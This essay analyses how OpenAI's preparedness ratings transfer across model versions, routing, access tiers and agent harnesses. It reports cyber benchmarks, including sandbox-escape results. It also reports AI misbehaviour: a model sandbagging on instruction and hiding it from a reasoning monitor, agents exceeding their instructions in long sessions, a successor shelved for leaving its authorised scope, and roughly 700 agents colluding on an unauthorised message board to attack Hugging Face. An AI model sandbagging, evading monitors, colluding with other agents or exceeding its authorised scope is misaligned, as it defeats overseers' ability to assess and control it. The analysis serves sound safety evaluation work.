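OpenAI kept automatic routing when it replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and made the fast model, GPT-5.1 Instant, better at hard questions. It said this model could do some light reasoning. That makes the old division between fast and reasoning models less useful for ratings, because part of the case for exempting a fast model from safeguards is that it doesn't reason.

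A month later, with GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for users on the Free plan and Go, its cheapest subscription. They would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose Thinking. OpenAI said this would "maximize choice". The Decoder, citing WIRED, described it as removing a core feature from hundreds of millions of users. The typical answer on those plans may have become worse, but someone looking for dangerous help could still select the stronger model, so the change gave OpenAI no reason to lower a rating.

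Users on other paid plans, such as Plus and Pro, kept the feature. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a settings menu as "Auto-switch to Thinking", and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes a similar option to turn switching on or off. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published preparedness tests for any of these routing changes. It wouldn't need to if it had already rated the models on the assumption that users can choose between them. But a change to which requests a safeguard covers calls for at least a new check of the safeguards.

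Later system cards cover individual models more than the routed product. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI reports content-safety scores for Instant and Thinking in separate columns. The GPT-5.4 card, from March 2026, covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking. This makes it easier to tell which model a result belongs to, but the cards don't assess the models and router together.

That combination could span two releases. There was no GPT-5.3 Thinking, and in March 2026 ChatGPT offered GPT-5.3 Instant alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI called GPT-5.4 Thinking its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. GPT-5.3 Instant had come out two days earlier, so it presumably launched without them. With automatic switching on, a paying user could therefore have one message answered by a model with those safeguards and the next by a model without them. As with gpt-5-main in biology,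 this is acceptable if the fast model is well below High in cybersecurity.

By October 2026, users of GPT-6 mostly chose how much ChatGPT should think. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol answers at every level from Instant to Extra High, while the Pro level uses GPT-6 Astra. Business customers still have an option to let ChatGPT add more thinking automatically. ChatGPT also still switches models automatically when some users reach their limits. On the $200 plan, users who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance get GPT-5.6 Thinking instead.

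According to OpenAI's release notes of 7 October, Free and Go users will have GPT-6 Luna, but the help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna, perhaps because OpenAI updated the two pages at different times. To find the rating that applies to an answer in ChatGPT, a user would need to know the plan, the thinking level and whether a limit had been reached, and then look up which model that combination uses.

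## GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra: ratings across a model series and across access levels

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming agents, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra became its first Critical model. OpenAI released many related models, including specialised versions, smaller versions and versions that differed only in their month of release. For each one, it had to decide whether the existing rating still applied.

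### From the Codex models to GPT-5.4 Thinking

OpenAI trains special versions of its models for Codex, its product for programming agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The newer model could work on one task over millions of tokens by condensing its earlier work. OpenAI still rated it below High, but expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future".

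The next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was a version of GPT-5.2 that OpenAI said had "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities". Footnote 6 of version 2 of the Preparedness Framework makes an exception for such gains, so the lenient default for fine-tuned models didn't apply. OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.2-Codex and again found it below High.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High but said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. A month later, the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card reported results for four models on OpenAI's 15 simulated networks. As before, one success in 16 trials counts as a pass.

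| Model | Networks passed, of 15 | Passed among the 11 that all four models tried | Cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 (4 not tried) | 7 | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 8 | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 | 10 | High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11 | 10 | High |

OpenAI reports a 47% pass rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but this counts the four networks the model never attempted as failures. Its pass rate on the other 11 was 64%, so the published percentages overstate the gap between it and the later models.

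GPT-5.3-Codex passed five networks that GPT-5.2-Codex failed, and failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex passed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The security company Irregular reported in its *Model Evaluation* that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the long attack scenarios and looked "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Irregular described the High rating as a "conservative deployment posture".

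OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High and treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, although an outside tester could hardly tell the two models apart. That caution is fine for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it raises a doubt about GPT-5.2-Codex. If OpenAI couldn't rule out High for one model, it needs a clear difference between the two to rule it out for the other, and the published scores show only a modest one.

The doubt matters in practice because OpenAI used the older generation as a safeguard. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors look for suspicious activity in GPT-5.3-Codex and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2. This protects people only to the extent that GPT-5.2 is worse at hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten of the 11 shared networks and GPT-5.2 Thinking passed seven, so rerouting an attacker gives some protection but not much.

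### What OpenAI tested for GPT-5.4 Thinking

OpenAI could have given GPT-5.4 Thinking a High rating just because GPT-5.3-Codex had one. Instead OpenAI ran the model through three tests of its own, each linked to a skill that attackers had needed in past incidents with severe harm:

- professional capture-the-flag challenges, for finding and exploiting flaws;
- CVE-Bench, for doing so consistently in real web applications;
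- the simulated networks, for carrying out an attack from start to finish.

GPT-5.4 Thinking met the indicative threshold on all three evaluations. OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for High capability, partly because the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice an intruder. The rating therefore again means that OpenAI could not rule out High capability.

Test results conflict on which of the two High models is better at hacking. GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on the simulated networks and also scored lower on CVE-Bench. But Irregular tested a near-final checkpoint of GPT-5.4 Thinking and found that it solved 5 of 11 long attack scenarios, compared with one for GPT-5.2 and none for GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular may have changed the scenarios or its methods between the tests. Still, it would not have been safe to treat either model's results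 as an upper limit on the other's.

The coding models and the general-purpose models thus had different cybersecurity ratings for about a month. GPT-5.3 Instant was released during that month, presumably without safeguards for High cybersecurity capability.

### Two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol

By July 2026, OpenAI was treating its faster models as High in both cybersecurity and biology, like its flagship. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models treated this way: Sol (the flagship), Terra (cheaper) and Luna (cheapest). OpenAI adapted the safeguards to "each model's capability profile", so models at the same rating level did not all have the same safeguards.

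In August OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT, where they replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. After that, even everyday answers on the free plan came from a model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Codex and ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks, kept the July versions, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to different models in different products.

OpenAI handled this well by labelling the versions by month and giving the August ones their own ratings. These were again High in cybersecurity and biology and below High in AI self-improvement. In December 2024, OpenAI had dealt with a similar update to o1 by using a footnote to exclude the new version from the system card.

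### The evidence for Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. On 1 September it said that Astra met the threshold, and on 3 September it began releasing the model. For GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had not gone beyond "cannot rule out".

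OpenAI changed its mind partly because of a set of long tests against real software, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and some common tools, and watched it work. They could step in for safety reasons or to check a result, but could not offer ideas.

- In a widely used browser, Astra found several unknown flaws and after 29 hours had an attack that ran code outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the normal protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.
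- In the core of a hardened operating system, it found several unknown flaws and used one to give an ordinary user full control. This took less than 12 hours.

One way of reaching Critical requires exploits in many hardened systems, and a browser and an operating system are only two. But missing a Critical capability would be far worse than giving a Critical rating by mistake, so it was sensible not to wait for exploits in a dozen more systems.

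Irregular's tests of Astra gave different results from OpenAI's, but the two don't contradict each other because the setups and targets differed. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's sandboxes had no access to the public internet. OpenAI gave Astra web access, the standard Codex harness at its highest effort setting and up to 64 subagents, which are additional copies that the main agent can assign tasks to. A developer with only Irregular's results might well have rated Astra no higher than High.

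The Critical rating therefore reflects the model's weights combined with a harness, web access, many copies of the model and up to 41 hours of work. OpenAI assigns the rating to "Astra" without stating those conditions. This simplification is safe because anyone with the weights could add the rest.

Astra's Critical rating also can't become too low, because OpenAI has no higher level and a later, stronger version would still be Critical. OpenAI seems to apply the rating to the whole line of models. Its internal safeguards cover Astra checkpoints and "Astra-based models" generally, and it writes of "Astra-class models" without defining the class. OpenAI decided about pauses one workload at a time, and in early August it paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

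### One rating with several sets of safeguards

People who use Astra don't all get the same product. There are at least four arrangements:

- Most users get the default, with trained refusals and with monitors that can block an answer.
- Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get a stricter version of the refusals, which also covers most requests that could serve either attack or defence.
- Vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals.
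- A small group of testers got access for advanced cybersecurity work first, before OpenAI extended Daybreak Blue to Astra.

The difference between the default and Daybreak Blue is enormous. OpenAI measured how often each model completed requests of two kinds:

| Request | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a demonstration exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
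| Simulate an attack to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With default access, Astra, which is rated Critical, completed slightly less of this work than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is rated High. If OpenAI rated products by what they do for a user, default Astra might look safer than default Sol, and Astra under Daybreak Blue would need a different rating. The post-mitigation scores of the beta Framework had this problem.

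Version 2 avoids this by treating capability and safeguards separately, and OpenAI can count restricted access as a safeguard. A single Critical rating can therefore go with several sets of safeguards, and readers have to check which set a score applies to. Under the charts in its 1 September post, for example, OpenAI notes that Astra's results reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default configuration.

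The text is less clear on whether each arrangement needs its own finding. According to the system card, OpenAI's leadership found the safeguards sufficient for "Astra's public launch". Daybreak Blue has its own risk because someone could take over a vetted defender's account. OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat analysis and requires individual members to turn on additional account security, but it doesn't publish a separate conclusion for the programme.

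OpenAI also plans to expand Daybreak in phases. Under version 2, a significant change in deployment conditions can call for a new assessment. Admitting one more company would hardly be significant, so OpenAI might admit a thousand companies one at a time without ever calling for a new assessment, unless it compares the programme's size with its size at the last assessment.

Safeguards even differ between ordinary customers. OpenAI runs a monitor on Astra that looks for unauthorised actions and can halt a conversation. The monitor doesn't run in one of the two developer interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In the other, it can't halt certain requests because they aren't linked into one conversation. The reasons are technical and fairly convincing, but saying that "Astra has misalignment monitoring" is accurate only if the interface is named.

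### GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol

On 22 September, OpenAI added two cheaper models to the family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It gave them the same ratings and safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors rather than Astra's. OpenAI treated both as High but below Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement.

OpenAI ran its automated cybersecurity tests again on both. These are the best scores it gives in words, with a dash where it shows the result only in a chart:

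| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits for recently disclosed flaws in a browser component | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% | – |
| Finding flaws in browser components (SEC-Bench Pro) | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% | 79.1% |
| Turning known flaws into working attacks (ExploitGym) | – | 22.1% | 11.6% | 30.3% |
| Breaking out of protected environments (Sandbox Bench) | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

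The first row is the most informative. Astra had scored 100% on an older version of that test, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorized some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and got in through a different known flaw that it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built the new version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

The finding that GPT-6 Sol is below Critical looks well supported. The model is far behind Astra on the hardest tests and no better overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it needs less computation to reach a given result on ExploitGym. OpenAI cites only automated tests for this finding and doesn't mention a long expert-led test like Astra's. That omission would have been serious if GPT-6 Sol's results in the table had been close to Astra's.

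OpenAI skipped the biology tests for Critical capability on GPT-6 Luna. It wrote that Luna didn't need them because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for High. The argument is that GPT-5.6 Sol is below Critical and Luna is weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, so Luna is below Critical too. This is one of the clearest examples in OpenAI's system cards of transferring a rating from one model to another, and it resembles the European Code's comparison with a reference model.

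The second step has two weaknesses. First, the tests for High mostly measure whether a model can correct mistakes in laboratory work, while the tests for Critical measure whether it can predict how proteins and viruses behave, so a model can be worse at one and better at the other. Second, the models rank differently from one Critical test to another. GPT-6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the four tests and worse on the other two, and GPT-5.6 Sol beat Astra on one of the four.

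Refusals could also have lowered Luna's scores. Astra scored 63% on tacit laboratory knowledge as measured, and 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI notes that Luna tends to refuse legitimate requests, but it doesn't specify whether it corrected Luna's biology scores for refusals. Luna is probably below Critical anyway, since the larger models all failed to reach the thresholds, but a helpful-only version of Luna would have made a better comparison.

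OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to Astra's ability at about a fifth of the cost. No system card for it seems to be public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI rates it High, like GPT-6 Sol, or Critical, like Astra.

A model can come close to Astra in general and still be much worse at hacking, so OpenAI's claim doesn't establish how well GPT-6.1 Sol can hack. But its lower price makes a small gap in hacking ability less reassuring. If, hypothetically, GPT-6.1 Sol found a working attack in 20% of attempts, five independent attempts would produce at least one success 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5), for the price of one attempt with Astra. Astra's best rate on the recent browser flaws was 31.5%. Without test results, the cautious default would be to treat GPT-6.1 Sol as Critical.

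### Astra inside an always-on agent

A week after GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI announced "dots", agents that run around the clock. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, keeps working on recurring tasks without being asked and often hands parts of the work to subagents. About their capabilities, OpenAI wrote only that they run on Astra, which it treats as High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, and it referred readers to Astra's tests.

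Dots can safely inherit Astra's cybersecurity rating, because that rating is already the highest and no harness can raise it. In biology, Astra is rated below Critical, so the product could still reach a higher level than the model. One way to reach Critical is for a model to be connected to equipment and complete the production of a threat without human help, and a persistent agent with its own computer seems better suited to that than a chat window. Astra had tools in some of the biology tests for Critical, which narrows the gap between what was tested and the product, but OpenAI reports no biology test of dots.

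OpenAI gives no finding for dots on AI self-improvement. It rated Astra below High in that category, and Astra scored 78% on a test of finding real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments. An agent that keeps working for days and delegates to copies of itself may get more research done than one that answers a request and stops. That doesn't make dots High, but the model's rating is a weaker guide to the product in this category than in any other.

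Findings that Astra is "below" a threshold also depend on whether it performed as well as it could in the tests. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag (deliberately do badly) on questions about dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide this, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect secret sandbagging by Astra. This doesn't show that Astra held back in its preparedness tests, but any doubt about those results applies to dots too, because the ratings do.

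OpenAI did test whether its safeguards work in the new harness. They blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and simulated attacks both in dots and in Codex, and a similar share of the most dangerous requests in each. OpenAI also found that when it increased the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs in which the agent went moderately beyond its instructions rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. The weights were the same throughout, so testing only short sessions would have understated how often this happens in long ones.

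### The shelved successor

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

In Astra's system card, OpenAI called the model better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Astra never attacked the decoy systems that OpenAI had set up to test it. If OpenAI had assumed that an updated Astra would behave the same way, it would have released a model that its own tests show to be worse at staying within scope.

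The capability rating could have carried over without any testing, because a stronger successor to a Critical model is still Critical. This makes Critical the easiest rating to pass on to a new version. The case for the safeguards did need new testing, because it depends partly on how the model behaves. OpenAI counts unauthorised actions by Astra itself as one of the two main ways it could cause severe cyber harm, and treats the model's own good behaviour as the first protection against them. A successor with the same rating but worse behaviour would lack part of what made Astra's release acceptable. Permission to release is therefore perhaps harder to pass on for a Critical model than for one with a lower rating.

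### Whether a rating covers many copies working together

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested on ExploitGym. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

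Evaluators usually measure one agent at a time. They may give it many attempts, but the attempts don't learn from one another. Communication can matter far more than numbers. Take an invented attack with three steps, and suppose that any agent has a 10% chance of managing each step:

- One agent completes all three steps 0.1% of the time (0.1^3).
- At least one of 20 isolated agents does so about 2% of the time (1 − 0.999^20).
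- If the 20 agents share every solution, so that all of them can go on once one has solved a step, the group succeeds about 68% of the time ((1 − 0.9^20)^3).

The example assumes that agents can recognise a solution and pass it on, and that they don't all fail for the same reason. Copies of one model often do, so the real advantage would be smaller. But a test that counts successes among isolated attempts would give this group a success rate of 2%, however many times the evaluators repeated it.

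Version 2 does not prevent OpenAI from rating a group of agents. A thousand cooperating agents could count as one of the agentic systems that section 3.2 covers. The High threshold for AI self-improvement implies many copies of a model, since every OpenAI researcher would have an assistant. But OpenAI's tests in that category mostly measure how well a model does on a single task, such as fixing one bug.

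OpenAI came closest to testing a group when it gave Astra up to 64 subagents. These worked towards one goal in a purpose-built harness, whereas the agents in July organised themselves without permission. The difference doesn't affect Astra's rating, which is already Critical, but it could affect GPT-6 Sol's. OpenAI based its "below Critical" finding for GPT-6 Sol on automated tests, and it doesn't describe any cooperating agents in them. A large group of GPT-6 Sol agents might do things that a single one can't, and the published results don't show how large that group would have to be.

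Whether copies form a group at all depends on their inclinations as well as their skill. OpenAI has started to measure this with a browsing task in which the model can come across a message board that seems to belong to other agents and contains improper instructions. Among the runs in which the model found the board, the results were:

| Model | Tried to communicate | Carried out an unauthorised action |
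|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol have the same cybersecurity rating and similar hacking scores, but GPT-5.6 Sol was about three times as likely to contact its apparent peers. Preparedness ratings don't record that difference, because they measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. In the dots harness, whose rules discourage contact with outside agents, Astra ignored the board in every run. So the chance that copies of one model will start working together can change with the product, even when the weights and the rating stay the same.
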